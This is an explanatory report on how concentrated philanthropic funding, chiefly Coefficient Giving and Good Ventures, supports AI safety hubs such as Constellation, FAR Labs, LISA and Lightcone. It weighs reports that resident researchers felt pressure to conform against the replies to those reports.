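# Funder concentration behind AI safety hubs and the independence of their resident researchers

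## Shared AI safety offices and who pays for them

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many AI safety researchers work from a few shared offices, or hubs, in Berkeley, California, and in London. The hubs host people from several AI safety organizations, as well as independent researchers, who have no employer and live on grants or fellowships. A hub's operator is the organization that runs it and decides who may work there. A resident is anyone who regularly works at a hub, regardless of who pays them.

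Constellation is the best documented of the Berkeley hubs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs another, FAR Labs, and Lightcone Infrastructure ran a third, now closed. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a similar hub in London. All four operators have received money on the recommendation of one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Critics say this dependence affects what residents feel free to study or criticize, but some residents and some of the funder's staff disagree.

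### What a resident gets

Constellation provides more than desks. It employs an executive chef, whose meals help make the office a gathering place, and its staff run events, help founders start organizations and bring in senior decision-makers from outside the field for briefings. It also pays people to work there through fellowships. Constellation says its Visiting Fellowship gives full-time AI safety researchers three to six months of funding and a place in the Berkeley office. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes a five-month program in which newer researchers work with expert mentors and get help with their careers. A 2026 listing, *Astra Fellowship*, gives a stipend of $8,400 a month and a research budget of about $15,000 a month for computing, or $42,000 in pay and about $75,000 in computing over five months.

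More than 80 percent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, by Constellation's count. Some of them would presumably have found such jobs anyway, since the program picks promising people, but such a high rate still makes a place attractive to newcomers. The team behind Astra also supports the fellowship programs of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, so a resident may meet future employers as well as collaborators.

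Losing access to a hub usually hurts independent researchers more than employees. An employee keeps a salary, a manager and colleagues, and the employer can look for another desk. An independent researcher can lose the office, daily contact with peers and introductions that might have led to the next grant, all at once. A researcher on one of the hub's own fellowships could also lose their income. The difference is smaller when an employer's whole team works from the hub, because the employer then has to move too.

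Hubs also change what people work on, and their operators count this as a success. *Constellation Institute, Inc*, the operator's appeal to donors, reports that many researchers credit collaboration at the hub with better research, or even with a new research direction. A researcher may change direction after hearing a good argument or after noticing which projects get money, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which happened.

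### From Good Ventures to the desk

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, provide most of the money. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Instead, grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, investigate possible grants and make recommendations.

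The organization announced its new name on November 18, 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that the new name suited an adviser to many donors. Outside donors supplied over $100 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and over $200 million in 2025, according to Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants in all areas at around $1 billion, which would make the outside share about a fifth. The two large multi-donor funds that Coefficient Giving names deal with lead poisoning and economic growth, so the outside share in AI safety is probably smaller.

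TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported in September 2026 that the organization had directed about $7 billion since 2014 and expected to give $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving recommends a grant to a hub, Good Ventures usually pays it, and the hub's operator spends it on rent, staff, food and stipends for the benefit of residents. Often the same source also pays the resident or the resident's employer. TNW reported that Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit that used to run Constellation, received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy also recommended three grants totaling about $409,000 for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models have situational awareness. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*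 reproduces the grant record, which lists salaries, office space and computing as costs the money would cover. It is unknown how many residents get both their pay and their office space from this one source.

### Grants to the hubs

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for Constellation, an office used by people from roughly 20 organizations, including some of Open Philanthropy's own staff. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* describes Constellation as a project of Redwood at the time. Good Ventures' record of the same grant, also titled *Constellation — Coworking Space*, dates it to May 2023. A further $3.2 million for general support followed the June 2023 grant, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures gives its date. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* records two more grants in June 2024, totaling $16.75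 million, for research, workshops, residencies and fellowships. The known grants total $22.95 million.

Calculating a single-funder share (the fraction of an organization's income that comes from its largest funder) from those amounts also requires the operator's total income. Constellation became a separate nonprofit in 2023 and is now legally named Constellation Institute, Inc. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* summarizes its first tax return, which shows income of $5,958,891 for 2023. Redwood transferred $4,341,360 of this, or 73 percent, as a grant restricted to Constellation's use and other assets that belonged with the project. Fees for services brought in another $1,062,306, or 18 percent.

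The summary does not identify the original donor of the money Redwood transferred. If Open Philanthropy supplied all of it, its share of Constellation's 2023 income was at least 73 percent. Counting only the documented $3 million, the share was 50 percent, assuming Redwood had spent none of it before the transfer. Open Philanthropy may also have paid some of the fees, since its staff used the office.

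The 2024 figures cannot be used to calculate what share of income came from the two grants of June 2024. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists income of $12.6 million for that year, while Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* lists $13.1 million. Both list $18.3 million in assets. The two grants total more than either income figure, probably because part of the award was due in later years. This cannot be checked because US charities of this kind do not have to publish their donors' names.

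**FAR.AI.** Open Philanthropy recommended $280,000 specifically for FAR Labs, the Berkeley office, though the grant record gives no date. It also recommended $645,750 to FAR.AI for projects by independent researchers, which makes FAR.AI another operator that handles money for researchers as well as for office space.

The larger sums go to FAR.AI as a whole. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, but not the amount from each: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and an AI Safety Fund supported by an industry body. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in September 2025. If that grant is part of the announced total, a single funder committed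 about 95 percent of the money if the total was only a little over $30 million, and 72 percent if it was $40 million.

FAR.AI limits its dependence on for-profit AI developers by capping their share of its annual revenue at 10 percent, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. The cap does not cover foundations. There are no public figures on how funders split the cost of the Berkeley office.

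The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has received four known grants, worth about $3.4 million in total. Open Philanthropy recommended $237,000 for general support. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space* records £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years for the office. Two more general support grants followed, one of £563,600 (about $739,000) in July 2024 (Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support*) and one of £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*). These records omit LISA's total income, so we can't use them to calculate the share that came from any single funder.

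Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* lists $4.5 million in general support for Lightcone Infrastructure in September 2022 and another $3 million in October 2023.

### Coefficient Giving's share of the field

A hub or researcher unhappy with one funder can in principle go to another, so the size of the other funders matters. Coefficient Giving does not dispute that they are small. In October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and invited other donors to correct its blind spots.

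Estimates of that share vary because people divide by different totals. A December 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, put Good Ventures at more than half of philanthropic funding, which excludes governments and industry. Its author had recently recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and noted that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists each funder's AI safety giving separately, which allows a more explicit calculation. The figures below come from its mid-2026 version, and the shares are calculated from them.

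| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| All others listed | $29 million | $50 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

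Many of these numbers are best guesses. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only grants it has made public, so the real one may be higher. Some money is counted twice because one listed funder gives through another. The list leaves out governments and the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves, and including either would lower Coefficient Giving's share. That share is expected to fall in 2026, even as its AI safety budget more than doubles, because other funding is growing faster, with some of that growth coming from AI company wealth.

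### What a single-funder share can and cannot show

Redwood's finances as they stood in early 2023, when it still ran Constellation, make a useful example. Its known funding since 2021 consisted of $20 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About a third of the money was for Constellation. The single-funder share was therefore

20 ÷ (20 + 1.27) = 0.94, or 94 percent.

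The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had promised Redwood another $6.6 million. The money never arrived. With it, the share would have been

20 ÷ (20 + 1.27 + 6.6) = 0.72, or 72 percent.

Open Philanthropy's contribution is the same in both lines. The difference of 22 percentage points in its share comes entirely from the failure of another donor, FTX, so a funder can end up with a dominant share without seeking one. Redwood would not have been independent of Open Philanthropy even with the FTX money. Reducing Open Philanthropy's share to half would have taken $20 million from other donors.

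Redwood depended on the funder behind its 94 percent share, and would have had to shrink drastically or find a replacement if that funder had left. The share does not by itself show influence, which requires that somebody acted differently because of the money. Funding could influence a hub's resident in four ways.

One way a funder can influence resident researchers is through its decisions on grants and renewals. A researcher who expects to apply again has a reason to choose projects the grantmaker is likely to favor and to keep quiet about its mistakes. This self-censorship can happen without any threat or instruction, and it is hard to document because work that was never written leaves little evidence.

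A funder's influence over access to a hub comes through the hub's operator. An operator that needs its grant renewed may prefer residents whose work the funder values, or hesitate to host someone who has publicly attacked the funder. The funder may never learn that this person applied. This can also affect residents whose salaries come from elsewhere, since they still need the office space.

Grantmakers sometimes work from the hub, as Open Philanthropy's staff did at Constellation in 2023. They learn things about people and projects that they wouldn't learn from applications, which may improve their decisions. But a resident who criticizes a research program over lunch may be talking to the person who will assess the resident's next proposal. People also move between jobs at funders and hubs. Constellation's interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked at Coefficient Giving.

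If funders and operators choose residents who already share their view of which problems matter, the hub will lean toward that view even if nobody inside it ever feels pressure. Interviews with residents would miss this effect, because they could truthfully say they are free to disagree even if they seldom do. Detecting it would require comparing the people a hub admits with those it turns away and those who never apply.

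## Constellation: reports of pressure to conform and the replies

At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood Research, which then ran Constellation, a shared office. Most of the critique dealt with Redwood's research and its treatment of staff. In one short passage, the group reported that people at Constellation felt pressure to conform.

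### What Omega heard

The group described its members as two technical AI safety researchers, one senior and one junior, and others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. They wrote that they would have liked to sign the critique but thought it professionally unwise. They did not say whether they feared Redwood, Open Philanthropy or future employers. They also told readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

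The group's evidence came from conversations with current and former Redwood staff and with people who had spent time in or around the office. About ten or more people, five of them Constellation members, described pressure to conform or defer, for example in conversations over lunch. People also said they could not act as freely there as they would like. The group left out some details to protect its sources, but it sent Redwood a draft before publishing.

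The critique did not make clear whom people felt they had to defer to. When a commenter called Larks pushed back on the passage, Omega agreed that the matter was hard to judge and suggested that, to fit in, people may have felt they had to act as they thought the funders and senior leaders wanted.

That is a loose connection to the funder. Omega introduced it with a "maybe" and was interpreting what people had told the group, not quoting anyone. The reply grouped funders with senior leaders, so a reader cannot tell which mattered more. The consequence it described was social, that of not fitting in, and it did not mention anyone losing a grant or expecting to lose one.

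The count of five members is also hard to interpret. People from roughly 20 organizations used the office in 2023, so five members were probably a small minority, but Omega did not report how many members it had asked. The true number could be higher or lower than the count suggests, because unhappy people are more likely to talk to a critic but the most frightened may not talk to anyone.

Some of the testimony may also have come secondhand. Within hours of publication, the group checked the passage on the office with its primary contributor and removed a complaint about unwanted flirting that had happened elsewhere. Much of what readers learned about the office may have come through that one person. The critique's main writer, who had no technical background, later admitted to not scrutinizing some contributions thoroughly enough. The group corrected its mistakes quickly and kept a public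 log of the changes, but outsiders still cannot check the count of ten.

### Redwood's ties to its main funder

Omega also listed the connections between Redwood and Open Philanthropy, which had supplied nearly all of Redwood's known funding. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's four-member board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with a different grantmaker. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked from Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

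The group argued that these ties gave Redwood little reason to write up its work for outside evaluators, because its main funder could already learn about the work through the board, personal contacts and the office. The group also worried that Open Philanthropy might be unable to judge Redwood impartially.

The same ties that raised worries about favoritism toward Redwood could also put pressure on residents who worked for other organizations. A resident who thought Redwood's research was weak would have had to say so in Redwood's office, possibly to a grantmaker with personal ties to Redwood.

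One commenter defended the board seat, arguing that funders often take seats on the boards of organizations they support and that many people blamed FTX's investors for not doing so. This is a fair defense of the board seat, since a funder's representative can catch mistakes early. It does not address the personal relationships, which give a funder no similar benefit.

Redwood's leaders did not always follow their funder's advice. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, wrote that people at Open Philanthropy had warned him several times about growing too fast. He went ahead anyway, and later called it a mistake. But a visiting researcher on a six-month grant probably can't ignore a funder's advice as safely as a chief executive with a funder on his board.

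### The replies

Beth Barnes gave the clearest denial. She led ARC Evals (now METR), which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Her team had used Constellation's office while it was getting started, and she disclosed that she was socially very close to Redwood. She wrote that she felt very comfortable at Constellation as a woman and had never felt she needed to defer. She added that she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered other people, so her experience might not be strong evidence about theirs.

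Barnes's position is another reason for caution, because the head of a team with friends at the organization that runs the office risks less by disagreeing over lunch than a newcomer looking for a first job. Still, she put her name to her account and disclosed her ties, so readers can consider who she is when weighing it, which they cannot do with the accounts of Omega's unnamed sources.

Thomas accepted several of the criticisms of Redwood's management, writing that its rapid growth had contributed to some staff having an unexpectedly bad experience. He disputed some of the critique's claims about Redwood's research and did not address the conflicts of interest with funders. A reader found the omission surprising, since Redwood had seen the critique in advance, but expected a fuller response once the group published a separate post on Constellation.

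Omega had promised that post and had offered to show Redwood a draft. It was also going to examine how Open Philanthropy chose which research agendas to support. The post seems never to have appeared. The group's next critique, in June 2023, was of Conjecture, an AI company in London, and Omega planned to write about Anthropic after that. Omega then announced in *Omega's Shortform* that it was taking a short break. In May 2026, Omega's account on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, listed only three posts: the two critiques and an introduction to the series.

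The group's comments suggest exhaustion was a reason for stopping. The Redwood critique had taken at least 50 hours. After the Conjecture critique drew a hostile response, the non-technical author wrote about taking the negative feedback hard. The group also had difficulty finding people willing to do unpaid, anonymous work that might draw similar feedback. None of this points to pressure from a funder, but it meant that Redwood never had to answer a detailed account of the conflicts of interest at Constellation.

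Other people criticized Open Philanthropy under their own names. One was a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood and whose lab had received an Open Philanthropy grant. In the discussion below the Redwood critique, the professor wrote that the funder had passed over some excellent academics because of a bias against academia. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied publicly, blaming a backlog of applications after the collapse of FTX. The grantmaker admitted being slow to contact the academics and expected to agree with many of the professor's suggestions, but also conceded that they disagreed about the value of academic research and that this had probably made contacting the academics seem less urgent.

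This is the kind of open disagreement with a funder that critics say is missing, and it seems to have helped the people the professor recommended. But the professor had a university post and did not depend on a hub for a desk or a salary.

Other comments from people who used Constellation had little to do with independence. Omega published a late submission from a member, a current or former Redwood employee, who complained that unused servers had run up bills of more than $10,000 before anyone shut them down. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes worked at Constellation with the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, recommended it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 382* as a great place to work and meet people. He was announcing a fellowship in a few lines and had no reason to discuss pressure, so his recommendation shows little beyond the fact that he liked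 the place. These accounts all concern Constellation and may not apply to FAR Labs or LISA, which have different operators and residents.

### A comparison with Oxford

A 2024 discussion raised a different concern, about which ideas Constellation's residents took seriously. It began with a proposal for a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and that closed that year. The institute had been one of the few places where researchers could seriously discuss the risks of advanced AI before the subject became respectable.

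A researcher who had spent time at the institute and visited Constellation compared how people at each would respond to someone with a model of how aliens might build advanced AI. The researcher guessed that people at Constellation would chat about it for fifteen minutes at lunch, ask how it would help and go back to work. At the institute, four people might spend three hours on it at a whiteboard, and one of them would offer to draft a paper.

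The visitor also had the impression that Constellation's residents shared more assumptions than people at the institute, and that it would have been more acceptable at the institute to start a conversation about whether AI risk was real. The visitor did not describe anyone at Constellation being silenced, and had not been there for a while. The visitor wrote that Constellation's focus on the most important problems had advantages but probably made very new ideas less likely, and was not sure that Constellation should change.

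A person who worked from Constellation and disclosed close connections to it replied that most of the difference came from people's jobs. The institute had hired people to research whatever interested them, while most people at Constellation had employers who expected something more specific. They accepted that there was also a cultural difference but guessed that it was smaller, and suggested that Constellation might still be the best place in the world to get good answers about the aliens.

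The visitor agreed that jobs mattered but thought they did so mainly by shaping the culture. At the institute, even people with other duties had often joined discussions of the big open questions. The visitor felt less drawn to such discussions at Constellation, despite not having a job there. Job duties alone don't easily explain this, although a visitor will naturally talk less about speculative ideas if everyone else has work to get back to.

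### Five possible explanations

Fear of the funder is only one reason residents of a hub might hold back or come to sound alike. They might also defer to senior people, have shared the same views before they arrived, have jobs that leave little room for other questions, or have changed their minds after hearing good arguments.

Omega thought that people could speak and act more freely at Lightcone's office and at Open Philanthropy's own offices than at Constellation. This is evidence that fear of the funder does not fully explain the pressure to conform, since people who mainly feared grantmakers should have been most careful in a building full of them. The comparison is imperfect because many people in a funder's offices work for the funder and do not apply to it for grants.

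The comparison with Lightcone is more informative, because Open Philanthropy had funded Lightcone too. If Omega was right about the two hubs, the source of the money cannot by itself explain why people felt less free at Constellation. How often residents met grantmakers could still matter, since Omega did not report whether grantmakers spent as much time at Lightcone.

Fear of the funder should also vary with how much a person needs its money. OpenAI employees, whose salaries did not depend on Open Philanthropy, also worked from Constellation. If they felt as much pressure as researchers living on its grants, something else was probably responsible. Omega did not break down its five members by employer, so this cannot be tested with the published evidence.

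The group's decision to stay anonymous is better evidence of fear, but not necessarily of fear of Open Philanthropy. Another writer used a throwaway account to criticize Omega's anonymity as an invitation to abuse. A commenter concluded that people must be more afraid of posting criticism than expected. But objecting to an attack on Redwood was unlikely to offend Redwood's main funder, so the writer with the throwaway account was probably avoiding public controversy in general.

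**Deference to senior people** fits the lunchtime reports more closely. It can arise when some people at the table have much more experience or standing than others, even without a grant or a threat. Omega gave the example of a training camp in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23, where a speaker reportedly told participants that only one researcher had a good research agenda, that this researcher sent all his ideas to Redwood, and that working at Redwood was the best goal for them. A newcomer who believed this would have had a reason to agree with Redwood's staff even if Redwood had been entirely self-funded.

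Deference is sometimes sensible, since a newcomer will often be wrong where an experienced researcher is right. But at a hub where some of the senior people are grantmakers, deference is hard to separate from fear of the funder, and a resident who keeps quiet in front of a grantmaker may not know which is the reason.

Selection can explain why Barnes and Omega's sources had such different experiences, if she shared most residents' assumptions and they did not. Selection alone cannot produce complaints of pressure, because people who already agree have nothing to hold back, but the few who disagree may feel outnumbered. The visitor from Oxford also noticed shared assumptions. Omega reported that Redwood hired almost entirely from the effective altruism movement, but did not show that Redwood chose Constellation's other residents in the same way.

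In *aog's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user aog argued that people's views on advanced AI are suspiciously similar and may spread more through social networks than through independent reasoning. The post placed Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic in one "cluster" that favors practical safety techniques and cooperation with AI companies. aog thought such groups could be useful because members who share basic assumptions can work out new ideas without repeatedly defending those assumptions to outsiders. A hub may therefore relieve its residents of that pressure while exposing them to pressure to conform. aog also noted that most people within the cluster disagree on many important questions.

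Commenters disputed who belonged in this cluster, and some thought it should include Google DeepMind's safety researchers, whom Google pays. If those researchers hold much the same views as Constellation's residents, people can evidently reach those views without Coefficient Giving's money. Both groups may have read the same work, trained in the same programs or found the same arguments convincing.

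Job duties explain some of the contrast with Oxford, where the institute paid people to follow their curiosity, but they do not explain why people feel they must behave as funders and senior leaders want. Funders also influence the duties themselves, because grants help determine which jobs exist. A researcher hired to work on one safety technique may feel no pressure, even though an organization with a different funder might have hired the same person to study something else.

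Constellation presents the researchers who changed direction there as honestly persuaded, which would be a success for a hub. But researchers who are grateful for a desk are more likely to tell the operator that the place improved their work than that they gave up an idea to fit in. A better test would be to ask them anonymously a year after they left. Those who were convinced by the arguments should mostly still hold their new views, while those who changed only to fit in would have less reason to.

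## Lightcone: an office closed by its operators and a funder's withdrawal

Omega thought people could speak more freely at Lightcone's office than at Constellation. By the time Omega's critique appeared, Lightcone had closed that office. In 2024 Lightcone also lost access to Good Ventures' money. The funder caused this loss but not the office's closure.

### Why the office closed

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the LessWrong forum, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021. Three organizations, including FAR.AI, had their main office there. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, counting guests and people who came only for parties. The offices cost about $110,000 a month, made up of about $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, not counting Lightcone's own staff time.

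In late January 2023 Habryka's colleague Ben Pace told residents that the office would close on March 24. Pace had interviewed the heads of the three organizations and 13 other people who worked there, and thought two months would give them enough time to make new plans.

Habryka had built the office on the assumption that the community of effective altruists and AI safety researchers was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX, a large donor to the community, made him doubt it much more. By January he thought helping the community grow might well be harming the world. He suspected, for example, that some safety research had sped up the AI industry by making its products easier to sell.

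In October 2022, before FTX collapsed, Habryka wrote in a list of worries that he thought inner-circle dynamics in the Bay Area had become much worse once Lightcone and Constellation existed and there was more money and status around. He worried about being left out himself, even though he was well connected. He also admitted giving in to strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of Lightcone, which he called probably a terrible mistake. By his own account, then, Lightcone turned people away for reasons unrelated to their work, but he did not say that any funder had wanted this.

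Many researchers had told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in that social environment, and that they thought better after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from the core of the community. He did not know whether their work had improved. These secondhand reports resemble what Omega heard about Constellation, but they concern a whole social scene, so they cannot show that any one office or funder was responsible.

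Several influential people had also asked Habryka to delete critical LessWrong posts and comments or to threaten their authors with moderation. One topic was how little OpenAI seemed to care about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None of the people who asked had first posted a reply. Habryka did not name them, so it is unknown whether any worked for a funder.

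Pace's reasons were more practical. Running an office meant providing a basic resource and then staying out of people's way, which left little room to experiment. He saw few new collaborations except between people who already knew each other well. He still thought the office was worth supporting in its last months, but he expected Lightcone could do something better with its time.

When a reader asked whether cost had influenced the decision, Pace answered that it had not mattered much and that he expected Open Philanthropy would have been willing to keep paying. That was a guess, but Open Philanthropy recommended another grant for Lightcone in October 2023, so it had evidently not abandoned the organization. Residents lost their desks because the operators changed their minds, which can happen at a hub with any mix of funders.

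### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which together made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and would not fund new ones by default. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum and apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it better. He later confirmed that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, had made the decision. Berger also called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety.

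The announcement did not list all the areas. Readers worked out some of them from what grantees had heard, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Berger named research on whether AI systems could have moral status as one area that Good Ventures would not enter.

Lightcone was affected because of its place in the rationality community, a movement that grew partly around LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. Habryka wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone or other projects that did almost any rationality community building, even if it was only a small part of an organization's work. By his account, Lightcone therefore could not keep a grant for its AI safety work by finding another donor for the rest.

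Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two donors behind Good Ventures, joined the discussion under Berger's announcement. He has since deleted his account, so his comments no longer show his name, but other people's replies address him by name. He wrote that he had first tried to make narrower cuts, but gave up because he couldn't predict well enough from his impressions of a project when it applied which grants would lead to results he disliked.

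Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the funder who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, wrote that the LessWrong forum had been strongly positive for AI safety and would probably remain so for some time. This supports Habryka's claim that Lightcone lost the money for reasons other than staff judging its work to be poor. But Rose was discussing only LessWrong and a related site, not the rest of Lightcone's work.

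In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider recommendations on the moral status of AI. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. But at the end of 2025 Habryka wrote that grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still could not recommend Lightcone because of their funders' political and reputational constraints.

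### How Lightcone replaced the money

Lightcone had relied on three large funders: the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of the money the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped pay for a settlement with the FTX estate. In return, Lightcone would give up half of any money that the fund's process recommended for it until it had given up $1.29 million.

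Habryka made a very rough estimate of what remained of Lightcone's 2022 funding, treating the three sources as equal:

1 − 1/3 (FTX) − 1/3 (Open Philanthropy) − 1/6 (held back for the settlement) = 1/6.

By this estimate, Good Ventures' withdrawal cost Lightcone no more than the loss of FTX had. Together, the two losses cut Lightcone's spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million.

Individual donors filled part of the gap. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, both cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, gave $1 million each in 2023. A public appeal that ended in January 2025 raised a little over $2.1 million, against a goal of $3 million.

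The rest came from customers. Lightcone had bought a Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and opened it as Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programs. In 2025 Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Donations covered the $400,000 shortfall, a $1 million interest payment postponed from 2024, and $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects. Lightcone received about as much from customers as it needed from donors.

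This income also carries a risk of dependence, because more than a third of it came from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that was about to move some of its work to its own space. Some customers may also depend on Good Ventures grants, in which case part of the foundation's money still reaches Lighthaven indirectly.

At the end of 2025, Lightcone had enough money in the bank for less than a month. Habryka wanted $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and expected to close the organization and sell Lighthaven if he raised less than about $1.4 million. Lightcone had survived for more than a year after losing its funder, but it had a well-known forum, a property to rent out and wealthy supporters, none of which an independent researcher who lost a grant would have.

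### Reputation, or responsibility?

Habryka gave his explanation in a 2025 podcast episode with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a good project that carried little risk to Moskovitz's reputation could still go unfunded unless the low risk was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

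The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka also regretted this. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and instead sent a written response, which they read out at the end.

Moskovitz had already answered much the same charge in 2024. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame", though he did not deny that reputation mattered. Grants also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he wrote were scarcer than money. His example was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People there blamed Moskovitz for backing the man, although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for him.

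Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money did, regardless of what other people thought of him. He no longer wanted to find out that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. If this was his main reason, Habryka's account leaves out something important, since a donor can refuse on principle to fund an event even if nobody would ever learn who had paid for it. But the two motives can look the same to a grantee, because both make a donor avoid controversial people.

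Habryka knew Lightcone's finances and many of the people involved, but he was also a rejected grantee who thought Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole were bad for the world. He experienced the loss of the money first-hand, but his account of what went on between Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's staff is based on what other people told him and what Moskovitz wrote in public.

After Habryka described how he thought people at Open Philanthropy felt, Moskovitz agreed that his own decisions had had a chilling effect. He wrote that he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. This is a rare concession from the donor himself, but he was relying on Habryka's impression and did not say what anyone had stopped saying or doing.

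Habryka also wrote that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him several times from building tools to help other donors give money. He had mostly gathered this from conversations with its staff. Another commenter thought it natural that Tallinn, who already wanted to use such tools, should pay for them. Habryka replied that one of the projects was also meant to attract new donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and that he too wanted the field to have more funders.

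Other grantees gave accounts in a forum discussion titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. A contributor from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reported that Good Ventures was leaving areas that had supported much of the organization's work over the previous 18 months. Another donor had agreed to support its insect welfare research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding. These are first-hand reports of lost funding, but they don't describe anyone changing their views to keep it.

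The same discussion contained weaker evidence about whether politics affected Open Philanthropy's funding. When someone repeated Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy avoided funding anything even slightly right of center, the leader of another organization answered only, "This is false." Habryka objected that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy, whom he did not name, had told him it was very hesitant to fund work associated with the right. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy dealt with AI governance and policy, gave better evidence. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, but said its limits were much looser than Habryka had claimed. He added that Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors and had more trouble finding promising projects than finding money for them.

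### Criticism of AI companies

A separate dispute concerns whether the funder discourages criticism of the companies that build advanced AI. In October 2023, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues invited questions about jobs at Open Philanthropy (*AMA*, 2023). One person asked when someone worried about catastrophic risks should not work there. A commenter involved in AI policy answered that Open Philanthropy was cautious, wanted good relations with AI companies and sometimes pressed organizations not to disrupt the status quo. The commenter wrote that, in the harshest version of the criticism, Open Philanthropy might have done more harm than good by sending money and talented people toward those companies. The commenter did not name any organization it had pressed.

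A member of the AI governance team, who had joined that June, replied in a personal capacity that nobody working on AI there felt good about the status quo, and that colleagues held a range of views on almost everything. They had been excited about the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and had spent time finding more signatories.

The staff member also wrote that people often asked Open Philanthropy what it thought of a plan, and that staff would tell them if they thought it might be counterproductive. Much of the disagreement may come from conversations like these, because a grantee who needs a renewal may hear a warning in what the grantmaker meant as honest advice. Both could then describe the conversation truthfully and still disagree about whether the grantmaker had applied pressure.

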